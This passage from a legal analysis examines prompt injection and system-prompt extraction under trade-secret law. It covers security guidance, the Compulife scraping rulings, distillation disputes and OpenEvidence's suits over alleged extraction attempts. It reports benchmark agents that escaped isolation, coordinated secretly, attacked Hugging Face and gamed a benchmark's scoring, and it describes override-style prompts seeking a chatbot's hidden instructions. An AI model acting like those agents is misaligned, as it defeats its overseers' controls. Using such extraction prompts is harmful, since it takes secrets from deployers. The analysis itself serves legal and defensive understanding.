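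David C had already given this warning on 30 August 2023 in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, writing that prompt injection might be inherent in the technology and that there were "no surefire mitigations". He advised organisations to design their systems so that the worst thing the model was permitted to do would be acceptable to them.

### Limiting what a confused deputy can do

In the 2025 post, David C proposes treating the model as a "confused deputy", a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. The manufacturer's assistant fits this description if its database tool runs under an all-access account and a customer can get it to return other people's orders.

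In ordinary software, a programmer can usually fix a confused deputy, for example by making the component act only with the permissions of the person who made the request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no equivalent fix exists inside the model. The deployer can still reduce the privileges that a confused model could misuse. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining security risk, he writes, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs".

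He groups his recommendations under four headings, in line with a European standard on baseline security for AI systems:

- Developers, security teams and whoever owns the risk should understand that prompt injection exists and that no product will remove it.
- Designers should constrain what the system can do with safeguards in ordinary software, and not just try to keep malicious text away from the model.
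- Developers should make attacks harder, for instance by marking outside content as data. They should be wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase, and of any product that promises to "stop" prompt injection.
- Operators should log enough to notice an attack, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal one early.

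For the second of these he borrows a simple rule from an online discussion, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. An assistant reading Bob's email could not open Alice's files until it had finished with the email. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

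*Prompt Injection Hacking*, by the American lawyers Bush and Gray, gives a related test that security researchers call the "lethal trifecta". The worst leaks need an AI system with access to sensitive data, exposure to text an attacker can control, and a channel for sending data out. Removing any one of these prevents the worst outcome, even if the model remains open to injection. With an internal assistant, the deployer can choose which to remove. A public chatbot leaves much less choice, because an attacker can type the question and receive the data in the answer. The manufacturer could filter both questions and answers, but sensitive data is the only one of the three it can remove without closing the chatbot.

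### Where other guidance agrees and differs

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, ranks prompt injection first and disclosure of sensitive information second in its 2025 list for language-model applications. The seventh entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, advises developers that the system prompt, the hidden instructions given to the model, "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. Developers should keep credentials, user roles and permission structures out of it. A separate system should inspect the model's output, and checks on what a user may do must run in predictable software that an auditor can examine. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, the developer should split them among several agents, each with the least access its task requires.

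One of OWASP's examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. A customer who learns the limit gains little if the bank's own software enforces it, but may be able to talk his way past it if only the chatbot does. OWASP concludes that the real risk lies in what the developer wrongly entrusted to the prompt, rather than in the prompt's disclosure. It adds that attackers can work out many of the rules in a prompt by using the application, without ever seeing the exact wording.

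That reasoning suits passwords and permissions better than trade secrets. If the manufacturer's prompt contains its discount formula, a competitor does the damage just by reading it. The entry would still be awkward for an owner in court, because the owner is claiming secrecy for text that the entry tells developers not to treat as secret.

Government agencies have issued two joint documents that bear on the question. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency (NSA) with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain, lists ten practices for protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use. Much of it deals with data tampering rather than extraction, but the fifth practice applies directly. It says organisations should classify data by sensitivity, control access accordingly, and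 generally classify a system's output at the same level as its input. If the input includes a payroll file, the answer counts as payroll data, whatever it appears to contain, and may go only to people cleared for payroll, so nobody has to trust the model or a filter to judge which sentences are harmless. For details of such controls, the agencies refer readers to SP 800-53, a catalogue from NIST, the American standards institute.

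The second document, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), covers agents, systems in which a model plans and acts using tools. Its co-authors include the NSA, CISA and the NCSC. It also warns about confused deputies. In its example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

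In another scenario, a customer-support agent retrieves account records using permissions that software checked only at start-up. The agencies want permissions checked again for every request. OpenAI's search index nearly meets this standard. It checks permissions for each question, but the lists it uses can be up to an hour old.

These documents agree that the model should not decide who may see what, and that every component should have the least access it needs. They differ over filters. The agencies recommend prompt-injection filters, though they expect input controls to only partly reduce the risks. David C is more sceptical of filters that look for known bad phrases. The experiments partly support both positions, since filters stopped known attacks but failed against attackers who adapted.

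They differ more sharply over sensitive data. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, this would rule out an agent that answers questions from customer records, however good its access control. David C would allow more, because he asks whether the system can tolerate the remaining risk. The NCSC put its name to both positions within six months. In its latest statement, summarised in MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026), the NCSC urges organisations to limit agents' access, monitor them, and be able to shut them down immediately.

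### What legal weight the guidance has

None of this guidance is law, so a company breaks no law just by ignoring it. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) merely encourages organisations to review the advice on AI data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners state that their document is not legal advice.

Guidance can still affect a case, because the legal tests depend on words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate", and a court or regulator needs some standard for deciding what those words require. The clearest evidence comes from Britain, where the data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), enforces the UK GDPR. This is Britain's version of the European regulation, and its Article 32 imposes the same security duty.

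In October 2025 the ICO fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million after a breach that affected more than six million people. The ICO's *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice* covers relevant industry standards just before its findings. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ICO fines Capita £14m for data breaches*, the regulator cited NCSC guidance among several such standards when it identified Capita's failings. The ICO also held Capita to the company's own targets for responding to security alerts, as Mondaq's *ICO fines Capita £14 million for data breaches* reports, and rejected the argument that these were not legal obligations. A deployer that adopts an AI security policy and then ignores it may therefore be worse off than one whose policy promised less.

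Capita had also tested some systems only when it commissioned them, though they processed millions of records. The ICO lists this among the failings in *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) and tells other organisations to follow NCSC guidance on stopping intruders from moving through a network. A company that tests its assistant only at launch risks the same criticism, particularly if the provider later changes the model.

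The UK data regulator, the ICO, fined the genetics company 23andMe £2.31 million over an attack on customer accounts that lasted at least five months and reached the data of 155,592 people in Britain. The attackers tried passwords stolen from other websites, a technique called credential stuffing. The ICO's *23andMe penalty notice* (2025) faults the company for failing to require a second proof of identity at login, prepare for this kind of attack, or detect it. Lewis Silkin's *ICO fines 23andMe £2.3 million* (2025) notes that the ICO quoted its own security guidance throughout, and infers that it expects companies to have considered that guidance.

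Neither case involved a language model, but the ICO has begun to address them in its security guidance. Its *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) names indirect prompt injection as a threat and calls for layered defences, so that other controls contain the damage when one fails. It also tells organisations whose AI tools process high-risk personal data to assess the risks formally and follow the government's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice. A British deployer would now struggle to argue that the regulator had not warned it of the problem. It also could not simply blame its provider. Slaughter and May (2026) read another ICO decision, against the law firm DPP Law, as showing that a company cannot delegate responsibility for security to its suppliers.

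The position in American trade-secret law is less certain. Bush and Gray, who are practising lawyers, report that regulators and insurers increasingly treat NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework as the baseline for "reasonable" AI governance, but their observation would not bind a judge deciding whether an owner took reasonable measures. A litigant would probably use the guidance as evidence of what the owner could have known and what other precautions were available.

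### Whether a known, unfixable weakness makes reliance unreasonable

Suppose the manufacturer puts its discount formula in the system prompt of a public assistant, with a line telling the model not to reveal it, and a competitor extracts the formula. When the manufacturer sues, the competitor cites both of David C's posts and OWASP's entry. It argues that the authorities had warned since 2023 that models cannot reliably separate instructions from a user's text, and that nobody has found a fix. It concludes that an owner who relied on the model alone knew, or should have known, that this protection would fail.

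The manufacturer can reply that every form of protection has known weaknesses. Burglars can force filing cabinets and employees can break confidentiality agreements, yet courts accept both as reasonable measures. Posner did not require perfect security, and according to Mondaq, the ICO considered the state of the art and the cost of measures in Capita's case.

The reply is correct but does not settle the matter. If a weakness counted against an owner merely because nobody could remove it, no secret that an employee knew could qualify for protection. The competitor therefore also has to show that the manufacturer had a better option at a tolerable cost. The guidance helps with this, because the same documents that call the weakness unfixable recommend keeping sensitive material away from the model and enforcing permissions in other software. The manufacturer could have put the formula in a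 pricing tool. If that was cheap, its reliance on the model looks unreasonable, even if somebody might fix prompt injection next year.

The comparison with locks is also limited because breaking a lock is riskier and easier to detect. A burglar has to spend time at the door, where someone may catch him, and a forced lock shows damage. A person who asks a chatbot for its instructions risks very little, can try again immediately, and leaves no trace unless the deployer keeps logs. A court could therefore accept an ordinary lock as reasonable protection and reject an unmonitored model without contradicting itself.

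The manufacturer has a better case for material that the model must read to do its job, such as a detailed method for diagnosing faults that no separate tool can carry out. It cannot keep the method from the model without giving up the feature. It could still limit queries, filter answers, monitor use and forbid extraction in its terms, and then argue that no other reasonable protection was available. Bush and Gray quote a passage from *Christopher* that would help here, in which the court condemns taking a secret by deviousness when "countervailing defenses are not reasonably available". The lack of a fix therefore favours the owner of such material. The competitor would answer that the manufacturer could have kept the method out of a public product altogether, and David C's remark about unsuitable uses supports that answer. A court would then have to weigh the value of offering the feature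 to the public against the risk to the secret, and none of the guidance covers that comparison.

Knowingly accepting a risk can also count against a deployer that holds personal data. When Capita left known vulnerabilities in place, the ICO took this as a sign that the company "had decided to accept the risk", as quoted by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Capita could have repaired those weaknesses, but nobody can remove the risk of prompt injection. Anyone who deploys a language model therefore accepts some of it, and David C tells organisations to manage what remains. A deployer would want a record showing which risks it could have removed and did, and why it judged the rest tolerable for the people whose data it held.

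### Whether automated attacks raise the standard

Cheaper attacks can make a precaution that once looked excessive reasonable, because a precaution is worth more when the loss it prevents is more likely. Suppose the discount formula is worth $1 million and moving it into a pricing tool costs $30,000. If the move lowers the chance of losing the formula by one percentage point, it saves an expected $10,000, and a court might excuse an owner who left the formula where it was. If automated attacks become common enough for the move to lower the chance by 20 points, it saves an expected $200,000, and the owner no longer has that excuse.

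An incident in July 2026 shows how far such automation can go. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into software and retrieve a string of text as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked.

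The agents pooled what they learned, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the others. Agents working this way against a chatbot could spread their questions over many accounts, which would weaken a limit on questions per user. The agents also worked out how to generate the string for any of their tasks within hours of setting up the message board. A company that reviews its logs once a week would be too late to stop attackers that fast.

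The report is weaker evidence about cost. It gives no price for the attack, and the agents ran on the computers of one of the world's best-funded AI companies, so it does not show that an ordinary competitor could afford the same. The agents also attacked ordinary computer systems rather than extracting a secret from a language model. The incident is therefore a warning about access control too, since agents can break into the software that enforces it. But engineers can repair that kind of flaw once they find it, whereas prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

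After July 2026, a deployer could not easily rely on *Christopher* to argue that an attack by large groups of cooperating agents was unforeseeable. The ICO had already told organisations in May that basic security "alone is not enough" against AI-powered threats. In *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue*, Nealon draws on Hugging Face to advise companies that run agents themselves. When updating their trade-secret protections, he says, these companies should examine what their agents are permitted and technically able to do, because the courts have given little certainty about who is liable when an agent goes wrong.

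## Compulife v. Newman and secrets behind a public query page

In Compulife v. Newman, a federal appeals court considered a case in which a program, rather than a person, queried a public web page with a secret behind it. The case involved an ordinary life insurance database rather than a language model, but it is the closest case to that of a deployer whose assistant answers the public.

Compulife Software sells insurance agents access to a database of premium rates from dozens of life insurers. Many of the rates are public, but Compulife often receives them before their release, and only its founder can use the program that combines them. Compulife encrypts the database and licenses it to customers. It also runs Term4Sale, a free website where anyone can enter an age, a sex and a few facts about health and get quotes. The site's software looks up the rates and returns only the quotes, so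 visitors never receive the database itself.

The Eleventh Circuit's *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2020) describes two ways that a competitor, David Rutstein, and three associates got the data. Rutstein emailed Compulife claiming to have an account through a licensed agent, and an executive sent him code that let his websites draw quotes from a licensee's copy of the database. The group also hired a hacker to "scrape" Term4Sale, using a bot that sent requests automatically and saved the answers. The bot requested quotes for every possible combination of customer details in one New York zip code and one in Florida. It made hundreds of thousands of queries, which would have taken people thousands of hours, and collected more than 43 million quotes in four days.

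Compulife sued over both. The first trial judge accepted that the database was a trade secret but rejected the claim over the bot because anyone could have obtained each quote it took.

### The 2020 ruling

The Eleventh Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Alabama, Florida and Georgia, set that judgment aside. Judge Newsom wrote that the trial judge was wrong to treat public access as decisive. Public access matters to whether a secret exists, because an owner who allows too much access may have failed to take reasonable precautions, but it does not settle whether a rival took the secret by proper means.

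Newsom first noted that trade-secret law protects compilations even when their parts are public. That protection would be worthless if a rival could take every part without being liable for taking the whole. He reasoned that taking enough quotes amounts to taking the database, and that a "substantial portion" of it is sufficient.

Second, he reasoned that Compulife had implicitly allowed the world to take "as many quotes as is humanly possible", but a bot can take more. Collecting quotes by hand was therefore "unlikely ever to constitute improper means", while using a bot to collect an otherwise infeasible number "may well be". He compared the bot to the photographers' aeroplane in *Christopher*. He also cited a 2003 Virginia decision in which the owner's failure to restrict the use of its website did not make a bot's scraping proper. Compulife needed that point because, according to Proskauer's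 *Court rules that scraping of public data by competitor constitutes trade secret* (2024), Term4Sale had no user agreement at the time and added one only afterwards.

The judges did not decide who should win. They sent the case back for a trial judge to decide whether the group had taken enough of the database and whether its means were improper. The open page did not defeat Compulife's trade-secret claim, but it did defeat the company's claim under Florida's anti-hacking statute, which covers only computers behind a technological barrier.

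*A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring* (McCarthy, 2020) describes *Compulife* as the first federal appeals court decision in more than half a decade to expand liability for scraping. A year earlier, in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, another appeals court had narrowed that liability under the federal anti-hacking law.

### What the 2024 appeal upheld

A new judge held a second trial and found for Compulife on trade secrets. He ordered the defendants to stop and pay $184,225.87 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages. In *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit upheld that part of the judgment and made each of the four defendants liable for the full amount, whatever his share of the blame. It sent a separate copyright claim back for further findings.

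The defendants argued that new evidence showed Compulife had protected its database badly. The licensee whose copy Rutstein used had not signed a licence until 2015, after the events. Compulife had sent Rutstein the code without checking his story. And the public could take as many quotes from the website as it liked. Judge Brasher rejected these arguments. He reasoned that the licensee had always considered itself bound, and that Compulife could reasonably believe someone who asked for help on a real customer's behalf, though "perhaps" it should have required a second proof of identity. He also reasoned that nobody could practically have assembled the database by hand from the website.

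This reasoning would help a deployer, because one successful trick or one missing limit does not cancel an owner's other precautions. But the court did not decide from scratch in either opinion whether a public page with no query limit is compatible with reasonable measures. In 2020 the defendants had apparently not contested on appeal that the database was a trade secret, and in 2024 the court treated the point as settled unless the new evidence was substantially different. Compulife could also point to its encryption and licences, while a deployer that relies only on its model to withhold a secret would have no such measures.

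Brasher was more cautious than Newsom about improper means. He noted that scraping can be legitimate and that much of the internet depends on it. But he thought these defendants had gone further because they copied the order of Compulife's copyrighted code so that its server would accept their bot's requests, which he called deceptive. The distinction is thin, because any program that queries a website has to send requests in the form the site accepts, and the 2020 opinion had described a scraper's commands as similar to those of a legitimate program. A later court could apply the ruling to most scraping on this scale, or confine it to cases of copied code, which would leave out someone who questions a chatbot in plain English.

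The court also had to decide whether the group had taken enough of the database. Nobody knew what share the bot had captured, and the trial judge's estimate ran from 3 million quotes to 43.5 million. The appeal judges accepted indirect evidence instead. Compulife's revenue had fallen, fewer people had asked for free trials, and fewer of those who did had become subscribers, while its quotes kept appearing on the defendants' website.

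### Material that nobody was meant to see

Compulife wanted the public to see its quotes, and only the whole collection was secret. The manufacturer in the earlier examples does not want customers to see any of its discount formula. This helps the manufacturer, because no customer has implied permission to read any of it. But a formula may fit in a paragraph, which leaves the manufacturer worse off than Compulife, whose secret survived the public page because no person could collect enough of it by hand. If the assistant discloses the formula in one answer, a competitor will argue that it was readily ascertainable, and neither *Compulife* opinion contains an answer to that argument.

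The argument from scale is not much use either. Zhang and colleagues' attacks on document stores used 200 queries each, which a patient person could type in a day, and some extraction takes only a few. If legality depends on whether a person could do the extraction by hand, most extraction from an assistant is lawful.

*Compulife* can also be read more favorably to deployers. Newsom's remark about collecting by hand concerned quotes that Compulife offered to everyone, so it does not imply that collecting information this way is proper when the owner has tried to withhold it. He also did not think that acquisition had to be large in scale to be improper. Rutstein obtained the code through a short exchange of emails, and Newsom thought this was plausibly misrepresentation, which the statutes list among improper means.

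On that reading, the wording of the questions matters more than their number. A customer who asks what discount hospitals usually get, and receives the formula, has deceived nobody and has probably done nothing wrong by reading the answer. She might still be liable if she then used the formula knowing that the assistant had disclosed it by mistake. Newsom suggested the same rule about mistakes as an alternative basis for liability over Rutstein's emails. A competitor who tells the assistant that he is the manufacturer's auditor has told much the same lie as Rutstein, but to software. Someone who only asks the assistant to repeat its instructions has said nothing false, though he may know that the owner would object.

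Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* said courts had not yet analysed ways of getting material that an AI program isn't designed to provide. Under the two *Compulife* opinions, a judge could rule either way on the competitor's lie, and the opinions contain very little about the plain request.

*Compulife* fits much better if the manufacturer has moved the formula into a pricing tool, as the security guidance would favour. Like Term4Sale, the tool gives out one price at a time and keeps everything else on the server. If a competitor's bot then requests the price of every product in every quantity and works out the formula, the manufacturer can rely on *Compulife* almost directly. The competitor would argue that deducing a formula from prices is reverse engineering. The Eleventh Circuit has not addressed that argument, and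 the defendants never raised it in 2020. Newsom only noted that the federal statute expressly exempts reverse engineering while Florida's does not.

### Distillation as a test of the same reasoning

Companies that provide language models are now in a similar dispute with rivals over distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The companies object when a rival distils their models, which requires no break-in because the rival can collect answers through the same interface as any customer.

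Anthropic published the most detailed accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on 23 February 2026. It accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on commercial use from China. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

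The laboratories bought access from resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Many of the requests looked harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

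The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a keen human customer could reach in a few months. A limit on questions per account would have done little to stop the exchanges, and anyone looking at a single account might have seen nothing a human couldn't do. A provider arguing from scale, as Compulife did, would first have to show that the accounts were connected.

These figures come from Anthropic, the accuser, which made the attributions using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), has since supported the general accusation and names six Chinese companies, including these three. Anthropic later reported a total larger than the sixteen million exchanges. According to eWeek's *Anthropic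 Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, it told two senators in June that almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.

### The case for misappropriation

In Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, trade-secret litigator Sarah Tishler applies *Compulife* to distillation. On her theory, the secret is everything the teacher model learned in training, which cost billions of dollars and which its owner has released only through a controlled interface. Customers can get individual answers, as visitors could get individual quotes in *Compulife*, but a rival that collects millions of answers by machine may acquire something that no customer could. Tishler can easily imagine a court reaching that conclusion. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), another law firm, also cites *Compulife* to argue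 that reconstruction by an AI program may go beyond lawful reverse engineering.

The fraudulent accounts strengthen the case, because a company that conceals itself with thousands of fake customer accounts is more like Rutstein than like a visitor to Term4Sale. Anthropic can also cite its identity checks, detection systems and regional ban as protective measures.

The terms of service may help less than they appear to. According to Tishler, OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's are similar. But the statute's list of improper means refers to breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and a clause restricting what a customer may build with an answer does not oblige the customer to keep it secret. A breach might support a contract claim without making the answer a trade secret. Tishler regards the effect of such terms on improper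 means as an open question.

### The case for reverse engineering

The federal statute allows a company to buy a machine and study how it works. Paying for access to a model, questioning it and building a competing product from what it reveals is close to that. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to studying a finished program from outside, which American courts have allowed in copyright cases. Those cases relied on copyright's distinction between expression and function, so they support the comparison but don't decide the trade-secret question.

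Sokhansanj (2026) makes the most developed argument on this side in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. He points out that the distiller never sees the teacher's weights or code, and that ordinary answers are hard to call secret because anyone with an account can get them. *Compulife* concerned a proprietary database and copied code, and he finds neither in distillation. He would change his view if distillers were obtaining material that ordinary users cannot, such as a model's full hidden reasoning or the probabilities it assigns to each possible word, but he sees no evidence that they are.

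Anthropic's account partly conflicts with this. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, but does not say how far it succeeded. DeepSeek instead asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, which produces new text and need not disclose any hidden record.

Sokhansanj would deal with the false accounts under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, breaking a website's terms has generally not been enough for liability under that Act, but evading a ban with false credentials might be. He also warns that if every breach of terms counted as theft, the idea of theft would have no limit. A trade secret claim looks even harder to make in Europe. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, a post on the intellectual-property blog IPKat, calls it "a bit of a stretch"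 to treat answers available to thousands of users as secret, and notes that the Trade Secrets Directive allows reverse engineering.

### Which argument is stronger

A provider whose rival used thousands of fraudulent accounts has good evidence of improper means, but it has a harder time showing that the rival acquired a trade secret. Compulife's quotes came straight from the secret rates, so anyone who collected enough quotes could reproduce that part of the database. A student model trained on Claude's answers has different weights from Claude's and shares with Claude only behaviour that every paying customer can observe. To find a trade secret there, a court would have to treat that behaviour, taken as a whole, as secret. Even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which calls for sanctions on the Chinese laboratories, concedes that whether extracted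 answers qualify as trade secrets is a novel question.

A provider could try to fill this gap with the kind of indirect evidence the 2024 court accepted, by showing that a rival's model improved and that the provider lost customers to it. That inference is weaker here because a model can improve for many reasons, whereas Compulife's own quotes were visible on the defendants' website. Sokhansanj observes that DeepSeek, to which Anthropic attributed by far the fewest exchanges, makes some of China's most powerful models.

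The provider would also have to prove what the rival did with the answers. Tishler expects some defendants to say that they used another company's model only to check their own, which produces traffic that looks similar to distillation. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and he called it standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own.

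As of Tishler's article, no published decision had applied trade-secret law to distillation. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) argues that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller got access to the teacher model and what contracts or statutes limited that access. On this approach, a rival that paid for one account in its own name, under terms that allowed the use, would have a strong reverse-engineering defence, while one that used 20,000 false accounts after repeated bans would have a weak one, assuming the court first accepted that there was a secret to take.

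The manufacturer could face the same problem if it fine-tuned a public assistant on its confidential method for diagnosing faults. A competitor could submit thousands of invented faults, collect the diagnoses and train its own model to diagnose faults in much the same way. This could work even if the assistant never repeated a sentence from the confidential documents, so a filter that compares its answers with those documents might block nothing. To have a case, the manufacturer would want terms that forbid this use, checks on who opens accounts, and logs that it can search for patterns across accounts.

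## OpenEvidence's suits over its system prompt

In 2025 the medical-AI company OpenEvidence sued three competitors, accusing them of questioning its chatbot under false pretences to get confidential information. The chatbot answers doctors' clinical questions from recent medical research. Investors valued the company, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at $1 billion in February. That month it sued Pathway Medical, a less well-funded rival in Montreal, and in June it sued Doximity and Veracity Health. Unlike Compulife, OpenEvidence did not want users to see any part of its main secret.

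### The allegations against Pathway

According to OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), the main secret was its "system prompt code", the instructions that set the chatbot's role, tone, expertise and rules for answering. OpenEvidence called them one of its "crown jewels" and said it had refined them through years of experiments. It described them only in general terms, without quoting them.

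Anyone could ask a basic version of the chatbot two questions a week. Health professionals could ask the full version unlimited questions after registering with a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a number the US government assigns to healthcare providers. OpenEvidence alleged that Louis Mullie, Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, registered in September 2024 with the NPI of a real practitioner in Florida.

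OpenEvidence alleged that on about 9 November, Mullie sent the chatbot dozens of prompts meant to get its instructions. In some, he asked openly. In one, he mentioned the side effects of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, then told the chatbot to ignore that and asked for its system prompt. Elsewhere he hid the request in medical language. For example, he asked which medication would make a patient answer questions the way the chatbot did, and noted that "medication" meant "instruction". He also typed "Haha pwned!!", gaming slang for humiliating an opponent. OpenEvidence presented this as evidence of malice, but by its own account the phrase is a stock example in articles about prompt injection, so he may have copied it from one.

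OpenEvidence did not know whether any of this had worked. It alleged that Pathway had "acquired or threatened to acquire" the prompt, but only "on information and belief" that Pathway had some of the text, perhaps in fragments collected over months. Lawyers use that phrase for something a plaintiff suspects but cannot yet show. OpenEvidence suspected it because Pathway had grown quickly and offered similar features.

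OpenEvidence pleaded that its employees and consultants signed confidentiality agreements and that only a few of them could see the prompt. It also said that it secured its premises, encrypted its code, trained the model to resist prompt injection, and checked users' National Provider Identifiers. According to the company, its terms of use forbade extraction, and it banned accounts it caught breaking this rule.

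Much of this list guards against other ways of losing the prompt. Confidentiality agreements restrain employees, and encryption protects against file theft. The measures that applied to a person typing questions were the model's training, the NPI check, the terms and the bans. The bans came late, because OpenEvidence discovered the activity only in December, at least three weeks after the chat. Its lawyers wrote to Pathway on 19 December demanding that it stop, and OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway tried to get in again after the letter, while engineers were still installing blocks. A ban at that point could prevent further attempts but could not have recovered a prompt the model had already disclosed.

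### Pathway's reply

On 16 June 2025, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. A judge deciding such a request assumes that the plaintiff's specific factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim.

Pathway Medical argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that OpenEvidence had never identified a secret. Federal judges in Massachusetts expect a plaintiff to describe its trade secret clearly enough for a layperson to understand and to separate what deserves protection from what doesn't. Pathway said OpenEvidence had instead offered metaphors such as "brain" and "blueprint" and had not shown the prompt to the court, even under seal. It added that some AI companies, including Anthropic, publish their system prompts. OpenEvidence would therefore have had to explain what made its own prompt worth protecting.

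Pathway mainly argued that it had obtained nothing. It said the case rested on a single 15-minute chat, in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. OpenEvidence had quoted the prompts but left out the answers. The Defend Trade Secrets Act defines misappropriation as acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, and Pathway argued that an attempt to acquire one is not enough.

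OpenEvidence had a partial answer, because the Act also lets a court issue an order against "threatened" misappropriation. That could stop Pathway from trying again, but would not entitle OpenEvidence to damages for a failed attempt. Sarah Tishler, the litigator who applied *Compulife* to distillation, treats failed attempts as the underlying issue in both the Pathway and Doximity suits. In Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law*, she asks whether trying to extract a secret through an AI interface is misappropriation if no secret comes out.

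Pathway also played down Mullie's use of another person's NPI. Mullie is licensed as a doctor in Canada, so he had no NPI, and Pathway said he had registered under his real name and email address. It alleged that OpenEvidence's technical lead of engineering, who is not a doctor, had opened a Pathway account as a credentialed physician. Pathway said both companies were benchmarking, which means testing a competitor's product to see how well it performs.

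OpenEvidence accepted that benchmarking is legitimate. It compared benchmarking to a soda maker buying and tasting a rival's soda, and prompt injection to sneaking onto the rival's premises to get the recipe.

Lawyers and scholars who followed the suits raised the argument that questioning a chatbot is lawful reverse engineering. Pathway did not make this argument, and it had little need to if it had obtained nothing. The argument would matter much more to a defendant who had extracted a prompt.

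### The suits against Doximity and Veracity

OpenEvidence sued Doximity, which runs a telehealth platform, on 20 June 2025. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* reports that OpenEvidence named Doximity's chief technology officer and its AI director as co-defendants and accused them of leading the attacks. Tishler describes the alleged effort as more coordinated than Pathway's. OpenEvidence said that senior executives posed as physicians and asked the chatbot for its "secret code". It also said they systematically repeated queries to build a set of questions and answers, which resembles distillation more than an attempt to extract the system prompt.

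Doximity denied the allegations. In September it asked the judge to dismiss the case, accusing OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). By November, two rivals had told the judge that OpenEvidence had waged a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation" against competitors.

The suit against Veracity Health, in a federal court in northern California, seems to have been narrower. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025), Veracity was accused of breaking OpenEvidence's terms of service to get access to the product and obtain information from it.

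### Whether getting past a refusal is like picking a lock

OpenEvidence's theory treats the model as protection for the prompt. The company argued that competitors may study a chatbot's answers but may not go after the hidden instructions that help produce them. The Weil lawyers in Chambers give this some support, noting that courts typically protect a product's visible features far less than its hidden workings. OpenEvidence had trained its model not to reveal the prompt, so a user who disguised the request as a medical question would be deliberately getting around a refusal. The Weil lawyers compare this to injecting someone with truth serum in an old spy film. On this view, the trick is improper even if it is easy.

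*Christopher*, the aerial photography case, also helps this side. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, cited it when Bloomberg Government interviewed him about the Pathway suit. But he pointed out that aerial photography was expensive in 1970, whereas anyone can now use Google Earth. He sees a similar "arms race" in AI and expects that a court will eventually find that a model's maker did enough, even though someone clever can still get past its defences.

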